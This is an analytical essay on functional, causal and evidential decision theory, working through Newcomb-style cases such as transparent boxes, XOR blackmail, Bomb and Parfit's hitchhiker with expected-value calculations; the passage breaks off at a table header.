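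An agent can break a principle or give it up. It is harder for her to depart from her decision function, because whatever she decides is that function's output. An FDT agent chooses only this output and doesn't choose which function to have.

A principle also covers only one kind of situation, whereas a decision function returns an act in any situation. Adopting the principle may have been one of the function's earlier outputs, and the agent's memory of adopting it may be one of the function's present inputs. If she never reconsiders the principle, it determines her choice at the boxes and can be treated as the function in this case.

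If she does reconsider, the predictor has read her principle but perhaps not the function that now determines her choice. Suppose the predictor applied "take one box" to the case in a single step, and she then spends an hour at the boxes working through the arguments for FDT. It isn't obvious that she and the predictor count as computing the same function, even if both arrive at "one box".

She may therefore be unsure what FDT recommends. Let d be her credence that the forecast depends on the function now deciding. If it doesn't, let p be the probability that the box is full. A natural way to extend FDT to her uncertainty is to average over the two possibilities:

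One-boxing: d × 990,000 + (1 − d) × 1,000,000p

Two-boxing: d × 11,000 + (1 − d) × (1,000,000p + 1,000)

The value of p cancels out, and one-boxing is worth 980,000d − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. She should one-box if d is above about 0.00102. At d = 0.01, one-boxing is worth $8,800 more. So an FDT agent who can reconsider should usually still take one box, as long as she gives slight credence to the predictor having captured her present reasoning.

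The calculation assumes that there is a fact, unknown to her, about whether the prediction depends on her choice in the functional theory's sense. MacAskill denies that there is such a fact, and Schwarz doubts that the supposition behind the $11,000 figure makes sense.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

An FDT agent whose function returns "one-box" has to suppose something impossible when she evaluates two-boxing, as if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. This is one of Schwarz's main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which sets out the problems he found in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he refereed it for a philosophy journal.

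In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, and derive a contradiction. But any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's supposition worked the same way, then supposing that the function returns "two-box" when it does not would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

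The agent's credences can also break the ordinary laws of probability when she supposes that her function returns "two-box". She should stay certain of elementary arithmetic, or she couldn't compare sums of money, but such arithmetic can entail that her supposition is false. She would then be certain of some claims and not of what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem of James Joyce's to show that agents with suitable preferences maximize expected utility, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes credences that obey the laws of probability.

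It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns a different act in this problem may hold fixed what it returns in others. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians routinely reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent only has to work out how this predictor's forecast would change, which requires much less than a general theory, and people are reasonably good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

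They also explain why she can't avoid the problem by imagining that she uses a different function. The predictor modelled the function she actually has, so for the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

Mathematicians can suppose that the twin prime conjecture is false because they don't know whether it is. An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what her function will return, so perhaps another way out is for her to treat each output as possible and ask what she should expect given that output. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. If the predictor looks only for a gene that is common among two-boxers, learning that her function returns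 "two-box" would be evidence that she has the gene. She would then one-box even though nothing about her decision function could have affected the prediction.

Counting only the evidence her output gives about other computations doesn't help either, because the predictor could use a computer program to check for the gene. The program's result is the output of a computation, and her own output would be evidence about it. FDT needs a relation that is stronger than evidence and avoids Schwarz's contradictions, but nobody has yet described one precisely.

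Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. That would work well with a predictor who reads principles, because if she had been a different kind of agent last week, the predictor would have read different principles, whereas her genes would have been the same. It works less well for the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, where supposing that one twin is a cooperator doesn't change the other. This is probably why Yudkowsky and Soares apply the supposition to the function, which both twins share.

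Because many people can share a function, FDT can also take account of events that have nothing to do with prediction. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable. A causal theorist in his place would stay childless and be happy.

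Some commenters on the post objected that the story is inconsistent, because the father would have needed the same reason to have children, and so would his own father, and so on back. Schwarz answers that the man only has to believe that his father probably faced this choice. That seems right, so FDT's defenders have to either accept the advice or explain why this sort of dependence shouldn't count.

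### Which function is the predictor computing?

Even if the supposition made sense, the agent would need to know which other processes compute her function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He describes a foreign calculator that is like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. Nothing inside the two machines determines whether they compute the same function. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator works out a sum and displays the negative of the answer. If the sign marks a positive number for them, the two calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation.

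The same could be true of a predictor's model. On one interpretation of its states, it computes the agent's function and FDT recommends one-boxing, but on another it doesn't and FDT recommends two-boxing.

Most philosophical accounts of when a physical process carries out a given computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones. MacAskill notes that there are usually many such mappings. If some process in the American economy happened to match the agent's decision function under one of these mappings, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

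Bentham's Bulldog raises this problem for functions that are merely similar, since a predictor hardly ever runs an exact copy of the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent's function returned "two-box", contrary to mathematical fact. Would a slightly different function in the predictor's head also have returned "two-box"? If this question has no answer, FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem.

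Demski replies, in a comment on MacAskill's post, that FDT was deliberately vague because it was meant as an umbrella for several theories. He prefers to defend updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the credences she had at the start of the problem. Applying it to a problem with one player doesn't require specifying which processes compute the same function. Demski adds that other theories face similar difficulties. For example, EDT has trouble with agents who are computer programs and can prove too much about what they will do.

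The reply shows that part of FDT doesn't need a theory of function identity. But updateless decision theory handles one-player problems well only when someone has already specified how the predictor responds to each policy. If the predictor may have read only a diary, the agent is still trying to find out whether its forecast responds to her present policy.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis about how an artificially intelligent system might choose, Barnett keeps causal dependence but has the agent evaluate policies instead of single acts. This avoids the question of whether two processes compute the same function, but Barnett must instead explain what a policy is and when it comes into existence, which the thesis discusses. If the predictor read a principle the agent had adopted, the natural answer is that the relevant policy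 began when the agent adopted that principle.

### Small changes in the predictor's method

MacAskill also objects that tiny differences between predictors can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a physical process inclines people to one-box and also mechanically puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone looks at the process, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in by hand. FDT's defenders would presumably recommend one-boxing, because a person is now making a prediction. But we can imagine this person as less and less sophisticated, until they barely understand what the process means or are simply following a checklist, and at some point the advice has to change.

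If the prediction depends on the choice either fully or not at all, moving from no dependence to full dependence turns a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing into a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing.

An advocate of FDT could answer that dependence comes in degrees. If d measured how strongly the forecast depends on her function, and not just how confident she is that it does, the advantage of one-boxing would still be 980,000d − 1,000 dollars. It would rise smoothly through zero as the predictor became more sophisticated. FDT's advice would still change at one point, but the two options would be worth the same there. EDT's advice changes the same way when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, and nobody thinks this counts against EDT.

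This answer would be convincing if anyone could say what a degree of subjunctive dependence is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, but not how to measure the weakening. If dependence instead has a sharp cutoff and the agent is only uncertain where it falls, her expected values will also vary smoothly, but MacAskill can still ask why rational choice should depend on which side of the cutoff she is actually on.

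### A pragmatic version

Some defenders of FDT would rather stop asking when two processes are really the same. A pragmatic version starts from CDT's answer and departs from it only where someone can construct an equivalence between the agent's decision process and something else. It has four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for processes in the world that are probably equivalent to the agent's own decision process.
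3. For each one, find the rule of choice that would be best if the other process changed along with hers. Weight the result by the probability that the equivalence is real. With the remaining probability, the rest of the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. Follow the best of these rules if it is worth more than CDT's act, and otherwise do what CDT recommends.

Two functions f and g are equivalent here if one can relabel inputs and outputs reversibly so that they match. If φ relabels the inputs and ψ the outputs, then for every relevant input x

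g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x))

MacAskill's calculators pass this test, with a ψ that adds or removes the minus sign, so the agent doesn't need to know what the foreigners mean by it. The equivalence may also be partial. For example, two thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry and still turn on the heating under the same conditions. Nobody has produced a relabelling that an agent could use to steer the American economy, so she can ignore the economy until someone does.

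One can find an equivalence by ordinary investigation, such as comparing two programs line by line, feeding them the same inputs and looking for a case where they differ, or running randomized trials to see whether a predictor relies on a gene. A predictor of principles must also be tested on people who change their minds at the boxes after thinking it over. If it predicted which people would do this, it has modelled how they decide, but if it was consistently wrong about them and right about everyone else, it read only their principles.

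The pragmatic version gives the expected advice about the three predictors. An agent should one-box against a predictor who does her calculation, and two-box against one who asks where she comes from. With the diary, she should estimate the probability that the entry reflects how she is now deciding, and one-box if that probability is above about one in a thousand. The advice may change several times as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, but each change would correspond to a difference she could investigate.

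These are real improvements, but they create problems. An agent who isn't clever enough to find an existing equivalence falls back on CDT, so two people facing the same predictor may rightly choose differently. Relabelling is also too easy when there are only two outputs. The presence or absence of a gene matches "two-box" or "one-box" very well, and the pragmatic theory rules it out by also requiring the match to hold when the agent's decision process changes. Yet the theory counts twins as equivalent because their reasoning is the same, even though tampering with one twin's brain wouldn't change her sister's choice. So although it replaces a general theory with a set of working tests, it still needs some view about which matches matter.

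### A predictor who pays causal decision theorists

The calculator and diary cases both involve output-readers, which respond to what the agent will do. Suppose instead that a content-reader examines which decision theory the agent holds. It fills the opaque box if it finds that she holds CDT, whatever she will do, and otherwise leaves the box empty. It identifies her theory correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the transparent box contains $1,000 as usual.

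An FDT agent supposes that her function returns "one-box" and then that it returns "two-box". The content-reader responds to which function she has, not to what it returns, so the box is 1 per cent likely to be full in both cases. She therefore takes both boxes and can expect $11,000. An evidential decision theorist who knows which theory she holds does the same and can expect the same amount. A causal decision theorist also takes both boxes but can expect $991,000, which is $980,000 more.

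Yudkowsky and Soares regard such problems as unfair. They think it is reasonable to judge agents by how they fare with a predictor of their acts, because agents have a say in what they do. But agents may have no say in which procedure they use to decide. On this view, the content-reader penalizes people for the procedure they use rather than for an act, such as taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

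Schwarz replies that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which she cannot affect when she chooses. Calling the problem fair requires counting the contents as depending on her choice, and she denies that they do.

Schwarz makes a similar point about Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. He sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, since each demon favours people with a certain disposition. However, only in the original problem is that disposition about the choice the agent is making. Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of fairness allows payoffs to depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand, so it excludes the Revenge. But someone who asks which disposition is best over a lifetime has no obvious reason to ignore dilemmas like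 the Revenge.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the restriction to fair problems by arguing that critics would never demand so much of any other method of making decisions. That is a good defence against the mere fact that FDT can lose. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and agrees that this is no evidence against FDT. But it argues that acting rationally doesn't always earn the most money, so the earnings of FDT agents elsewhere aren't evidence for FDT either. The two sides can therefore agree about the content-reader and still disagree about whether money is ever a test of rationality.

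### If the agent could change her theory

Suppose that the agent can change her decision theory before the predictor examines her, at no cost. The change is then an act with ordinary causal effects on the reading, and the theories give the following advice:

| What the predictor reads | A CDT agent should | An EDT agent who will remember her principle should | An FDT agent should |
|---|---|---|---|
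| The act her theory will produce | Change to a theory that one-boxes here | Change to a theory that one-boxes here | Keep her theory |
| Whether she holds CDT | Keep her theory | Change to CDT | Change to CDT |

With the content-reader, all three theories agree that it is best to be a causal decision theorist, and an agent who isn't one should pay up to $980,000 to become one.

With the output-reader, FDT is the only one of the three that recommends keeping itself. Yudkowsky and Soares count this strongly in its favour because they would expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. They also note that CDT recommends a successor that differs from FDT. The successor departs from CDT in future dilemmas but keeps using it in any Newcomb problem already under way. A causal agent who changes today would therefore one-box against a predictor who examines her tomorrow and two-box against one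 who examined her yesterday.

The cases in the lower row of the table limit what self-endorsement can show. Any theory will lose to some content-reader, and a sensible theory would then advise its followers to abandon it if they could. So if self-endorsement is a test at all, it is a test only in fair problems, and applying it requires settling the dispute about which problems are fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, so it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If long-dead predictors had filled boxes whose contents he didn't know, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew what was in them and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. In practice he would want her to use rough rules of thumb, because no human could do any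 of these theories' calculations all day.

MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters and theories. This leads to much the same position as Parfit's on dispositions, although MacAskill objects to calling the result "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational but the act isn't.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT as a theory of how to commit oneself, and attributes its long-running dispute with academic decision theory to the two sides asking different questions. This reading fits the agent who can still change her theory, because she is choosing what to commit to. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares's own view less well, since they claim that one-boxing is rational even for someone who has never heard of the predictor before and has made no commitment.

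## What if the prediction predates the principle, or its result can be seen?

Adopting "take one box" earns the agent more in the standard case because the predictor reads her principle afterwards. If the predictor reads her before she adopts a principle, the theories can disagree about which one to adopt. If she adopts her principle before the reading but later sees what the predictor did, the theories can agree about which principle to adopt but disagree about whether to follow it. EDT may then recommend breaking a principle that it recommended adopting, even if she knows very little about herself.

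### A reading taken at birth

Suppose a predictor examined the agent's temperament when she was a baby. It filled the opaque box if she was cautious and left it empty if she was bold. Half of all babies are cautious. Of these, 70 per cent grow up to adopt the principle "take one box", compared with 30 per cent of bold babies. The agent is now thirty, doesn't know which kind of baby she was, and is choosing a principle she is certain to follow.

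CDT holds the probability of a full box at 0.5, as it does when the predictor looks only at a gene, and recommends "take both" because that adds $1,000.

For EDT, the probability of a full box is 0.7 if she adopts "take one box" and 0.3 if she adopts "take both". The two principles are worth $700,000 and $301,000, so EDT recommends "take one box".

There are two reasons to doubt EDT's figures. First, most people know by the age of thirty whether they are cautious. If the agent is sure of her temperament, and it hasn't changed, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice of principle, and EDT also recommends "take both". Second, the percentages may not apply to her. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, point out that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke in the smoking case, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Similarly, if everybody chose a principle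 by EDT and trusted these percentages, both cautious and bold people would adopt "take one box", and temperament would no longer predict which principle someone adopts. The percentages can be accurate only if many people choose their principles in some other way. EDT therefore recommends adopting "take one box" only if the agent knows little about her own temperament and thinks that she resembles those other people.

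FDT's advice depends on how the predictor used what it saw. If the predictor consulted a table linking caution with one-boxing, FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. In a similar example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both.

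But the same paper holds that a prediction can depend on an agent's decision even if the predictor made it before she was born. The predictor might have worked out from the agent's DNA and likely upbringing how she would reason about the boxes as an adult. FDT would then recommend taking one box.

It can be hard to tell which kind of predictor an agent faces. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, Death may look up the man's location in an appointment book. The paper says that if the man thinks the book reliably predicts where he will be, he should regard its entries as depending on his decision. Yet the predictor that looks at eye colour is also reliable, since it is right about 99 per cent of blue-eyed people. The two verdicts are consistent only if a reliable predictor is one that would have been right about this agent whatever she had decided. A blue-eyed woman who took one box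 would have proved the eye-colour predictor wrong. An overall record of 99 correct forecasts in 100 therefore doesn't show that FDT recommends one-boxing. The agent would also need to know how often the predictor was right about blue-eyed people who took one box.

### Which moment counts as "beforehand"?

A causal theorist who asks which policy is best ex ante has to specify the moment of evaluation. Cooper and colleagues discuss this in an appendix, using a predictor who looks at the agent's genes and perhaps at the state of the universe when she was born. At any time after her birth, CDT's best policy is to take both boxes. But she could imagine a standpoint before her birth, from which she sets her genes to make her one-box or two-box. From there, CDT's best policy is to take one box. EDT recommends one-boxing from either standpoint, if she doesn't already know what her genes would lead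 her to choose.

Cooper and colleagues use an evidential standard for the best policy. They note that a causal theorist would rank policies the same way from a standpoint early enough that everything that depends on the policy is an effect of it. But if the predictor reads genes, nobody has ever occupied that standpoint. A causal theorist also has a good reason to reject it. She cares about causes because she wants to know what her choices can bring about, and no choice of hers could have brought about her genes.

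### The principle a causal agent would adopt today

As with the choice of a new theory, a CDT agent who adopts a principle today should treat past and future readings differently. Suppose she will visit ten predictors, each with its own pair of boxes and 99 per cent accurate. Four examined her last year, and the other six will examine her next week. She will keep to whatever principle she adopts today. Let p be her probability that a box filled or left empty last year contains the million.

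| Principle adopted today | Expected from the six who will read her next week | Expected from the four who read her last year |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box every time | $5,940,000 | $4,000,000 × p |
| Take both every time | $66,000 | $4,000,000 × p + $4,000 |
| Take one box if the reading comes after today, and both if it came before | $5,940,000 | $4,000,000 × p + $4,000 |

The last principle is best by CDT's standard, whatever p is. It is worth $4,000 more than always taking one box and $5,874,000 more than always taking both.

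The clause about dates does no harm with the six later predictors. They are output-readers, so they respond only to what the principle tells her to do with their own boxes, which is to take one box.

The date in her principle causes a problem if she can choose again. Suppose three of the six predictors examine her on Monday, and she reconsiders on Tuesday. Because those three readings are now in the past, CDT recommends a new principle that takes both boxes from those predictors. If they could foresee this on Monday, they would leave their boxes empty. To get the money, she has to keep the original date in her principle and not repeat the calculation later.

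Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a kind of inconsistency over time that a theory of rationality shouldn't have. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the inconsistency as rational. A causal theorist can compare it to advice about posting a letter, where hurrying makes sense before the last collection but achieves nothing afterwards. The comparison explains why the causal theory's advice changes, but an agent is still worse off if the predictors expect it to follow that advice.

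### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Now suppose the agent adopts her principle before the reading, but both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares take this version from Gary Drescher. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and is empty otherwise.

A principle for this problem has to say what to do in each of the two cases she might see, so there are four to choose from. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor and an agent who keeps to her principle, they have these values:

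| If the million is there | If it isn't | Expected value before the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

Before the reading, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the principle in the top row. (The simpler rule "take one box" is worth $10 less on average, because it tells her to leave the $1,000 behind even when the other box is visibly empty.)

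Then she looks and sees the million. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. EDT gives the same figures, because her act can't give her evidence about contents she is already certain of. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing even if she knows nothing about her principle, whereas with an opaque box it does so only if she is almost certain which principle she adopted.

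FDT still recommends taking one box. CDT and EDT agents add what they see to their beliefs and then calculate, but an FDT agent uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing, namely what her decision function returns when she sees a full box. If it returns "take one box", the predictor has probably filled the box, and this option is worth $990,010. If it returns "take both", she would probably be looking at an empty box instead, and this option is worth $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see the million and knows that taking both boxes won't make it disappear.

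Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes, because this guarantees the agent an extra $1,000. He grants that nearly everybody who takes one box leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent inclined to take both will find the million missing in 99 cases out of 100. But that is a reason to be disposed to leave the $1,000, and Schwarz can accept it as such. It is less clearly a reason for an agent who has already found the million to leave the $1,000. An evidential theorist who takes one box when the boxes are opaque can consistently take both when the contents are visible.

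Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, and that an EDT agent would pay not to see the boxes. An EDT agent who is going to look will take both boxes, so she can expect $11,000. With a blindfold on, she would face the ordinary problem, and if she weren't certain of her principle, she would take one box and expect $990,000. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold if she could buy it before the reading.

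An evidential theorist can answer that being able to look not only informs her but also affects whether the million is there, because the predictor responds to what she would do after looking. That is a fair answer if she buys the blindfold before the reading. But if the predictor also foresaw whether she would wear one, EDT recommends buying it even after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, when it is much harder to see what she would be paying for.

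### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail is a case in which EDT abandons the best principle and CDT keeps to it. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

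- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.) The letter explains all this, so she knows why she received it.

Let t be the probability that she has termites. Somebody whose principle is to pay receives the letter only if her house is sound, and somebody whose principle is to refuse receives it only if her house is infested. Their expected losses are

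Pay: t × 1,000,000 + (1 − t) × 1,000

Refuse: t × 1,000,000

If t is 0.01, paying has an expected cost of $10,990 and refusing $10,000. Before she hears from the predictor, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the principle of refusing, because neither principle has any bearing on whether she has termites. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 even when no letter arrives, which makes refusing better by $1,000 instead of $990. The verdict is the same.)

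Once the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying. If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she can be sure that she has termites and has lost $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying would cost her $1,000 without affecting whether she has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because a different output would change the circumstances in which she receives the letter, but not whether she has termites.

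Homeowners who are disposed to refuse do better as a group than those who are disposed to pay. Suppose there are 10,000 of each, and 1 per cent of each group have termites. The predictor sends letters to the 9,900 payers without termites and collects $9.9 million. It also sends letters to the 100 refusers with termites and collects nothing. Both groups have 100 infested houses. An evidential theorist can point out that everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house, while everyone who receives it and refuses has termites. One-boxers make a similar comparison when they point out how much richer they are. But the recipients who paid look fortunate only because the predictor doesn't write to payers who have termites. Comparing everyone in the two groups removes this selection effect.

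An EDT agent who receives the letter pays only if her act would give her evidence about termites that her knowledge of her principle doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the tickle defence doesn't help here, because she pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge. This is right if the predictor infallibly foresees her act, lapses included, and she isn't already certain that she will refuse. But if the predictor reads only the principle she adopted, and she knows which one that was, EDT recommends keeping the $1,000. The letter then shows that she has termites if she adopted "refuse" and that she has none if she adopted "pay", and what she does now is no further evidence either way.

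### The bomb

An agent who keeps to her principle gives up $1,000 with the transparent boxes, but she gives up her life in Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. She must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that she would take Right. If it had forecast Left, it would not have put a bomb in the box. Only one in a trillion trillion of its forecasts is wrong. She is the last person in the universe and nobody will predict her actions again, so she can't gain anything later from how she chooses now.

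In the version from *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the predictor forecast specifically what she would do if she saw a bomb. Suppose she could have adopted a principle before the forecast, and let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for her to lose as her life. If her principle is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly never see one, and her expected loss is D divided by a trillion trillion. If her principle is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and pay $100. "Take Left" is the better principle unless D is more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If D is $10 million, the expected loss from "Take Left" is far less than a cent. CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend adopting it.

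But she can now see the bomb. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, while under FDT she should take Left, even though she knows this will kill her.

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls guaranteed payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the option with the best outcome. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to answer this charge, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics overlook how the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. This dependence explains why FDT recommends Left, but a critic can understand it and still object, because the agent can see which forecast the predictor made.

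The stronger defence appeals to ex ante value. People who would take Left save $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, and the story is about only that one case. Almost any good policy looks terrible if we consider only the people it harms. For example, it may be sensible to get a vaccine that kills one person in ten million, even though it is bad for the person who dies.

The comparison breaks down in an important way, because someone who has had a fatal reaction to a vaccine can't go back and refuse it, but the agent in Bomb learns that she is the unlucky one while she can still save herself. Critics say that other people's success with her policy is no reason for her to die, and that no other theory in the dispute requires it. A defender can reply that if she were the sort of person who would save herself here, she would almost certainly have had to pay the $100. That is true,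 but she can now save her life by paying only $100.

Defenders also question whether her certainty is complete. If the predictor were infallible, a person who would take Left could never see the bomb, so asking what she should do on seeing it would be asking about an impossible situation. The situation is possible for her only because the predictor has a failure rate, which is a fact about the probabilities before she looked. Defenders conclude that we should evaluate her choice by those probabilities. It isn't obvious why this follows. A doctor needs to know how common a disease is to interpret a test, but once she is certain of the diagnosis, she no longer needs that figure to choose a treatment.

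The conflict remains even though nobody could be confident of a failure rate that small. A Left-taker who saw a bomb should conclude that the predictor was probably broken or malicious. But suppose that before looking she thinks there is one chance in a million that the predictor put a bomb in Left without regard to its forecast. If D is $10 million, this adds only $10 to the expected cost of the principle "take Left", which is still much less than $100. The principle stops being the best one only when that chance exceeds about one in a hundred thousand, so the same conflict would arise with a much more ordinary predictor.

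### Choosing a whole policy

In each case, all three theories recommend the same principle before the prediction, but some of them recommend breaking it after the observation:

| What she sees | Best principle beforehand | CDT now | EDT now | FDT now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The million in a transparent box | Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Take both | Leave the $1,000 |
| The letter about termites | Refuse to pay | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
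| The bomb in Left | Take Left | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left |

Updateless choice restores the agreement. In updateless EDT and updateless CDT, a policy assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. She compares policies using the credences she had before observing anything, then takes the act that the best policy assigns to what she has observed.

With the transparent boxes, she computes the table of four principles and follows the top row, whatever she sees in the boxes. She still uses what she sees, since she takes both boxes if the million is missing, but she doesn't use it to update the probabilities with which she compares policies. In XOR blackmail she refuses to pay, and in Bomb she takes Left.

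FDT already does this in all three cases, because it uses an observation to select the output, not to revise the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would rather define FDT over whole policies than over single acts. The difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

Updateless choice removes the disagreement that arises when the agent can see the prediction's result, but not the one that arises when the prediction predates her principle. If the predictor looked at her genes, updateless CDT still takes both boxes when it evaluates policies from any standpoint after her birth, while updateless EDT may take one. CDT agrees with the other theories only if its standpoint is before the predictor examines the agent and before she observes the result.

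The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to choose an outcome she knows is worse for her. Some people think Bomb is reason enough to reject any theory that demands this. But someone who would leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million has already accepted a small loss of the same kind, so the size of the loss can't be her only objection. She could consistently take Right if she objected that D has no limit, because no sum of money would then compensate for even the smallest chance of death. Few people live as though that were true, since they cross roads to save a few dollars.

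A further problem is how much of what she has learned an updateless agent has to set aside. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100 even after seeing the coin land tails, when she gets nothing in return.

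In a variant of the case, the outcome depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even, instead of on a coin toss. If she is 50 per cent confident of each answer before she calculates the digit, paying is again worth $4,950. To be updateless, she has to assess policies as if she hadn't done the calculation. She might also have to set aside her schooling, or even her knowledge of who she is and what she wants. If she sets aside enough of what she knows, it is unclear what probabilities she should have, and so which policy is best.

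An agent who actually adopted a principle before the reading can decide from the standpoint she had when she adopted it. But if she first hears of the predictor when she sees the bomb, she has no such standpoint, and updateless choice requires her to act on a policy she never had the chance to choose.

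## What changes when the predictor is another person with interests?

People infer one another's principles all the time, though less accurately than Newcomb's predictor, and usually because they want something. A lender wants her money back, and a blackmailer wants his victim to pay. Newcomb's predictor fills a box by a fixed rule and gains nothing from it, whereas a person with interests acts on what he infers only when it suits him, and he can adopt principles of his own. The best principle for an agent may then depend on other people's principles, which may depend on the agent's.

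### Parfit's Hitchhiker

In a story from Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city only if he thinks she will withdraw $1,000 when they arrive and give it to him. Nothing can force her to pay once she is there. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

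Suppose she adopts a principle before he stops, and keeps to it. Her expected losses are

Pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend adopting "pay", because adopting it causes the driver's favourable judgement. This holds for any driver accuracy above about 0.50025.

The theories disagree once she is safe. CDT recommends keeping the money, since paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. EDT also recommends keeping it, since she already knows she has survived. FDT recommends paying, because if her decision function returned "don't pay" in the city, the driver would probably have foreseen this and left her in the desert.

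Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in a different setting, and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that people are influenced by imagining dying in the desert or betraying someone who saved their life. But the betrayal may also be relevant to the decision. If the traveller cares about keeping her word, breaking it makes the outcome worse for her, so she has a reason to pay under all three theories.

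So far, the driver has followed a fixed rule. Now suppose that he cares only about money and that the trip costs him something. He should take a traveller only if $1,000 times his confidence that she will pay exceeds that cost. Suppose also that half of all travellers pay, and that he judges them correctly 70 per cent of the time, the accuracy that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* gives its driver. He is then 70 per cent confident that a traveller who seems honest will pay, and 30 per cent confident that one who seems dishonest will.

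| Cost of the trip to the driver | Whom he rescues | Her expected loss if she adopts "pay" | Her expected loss if she adopts "don't pay" |
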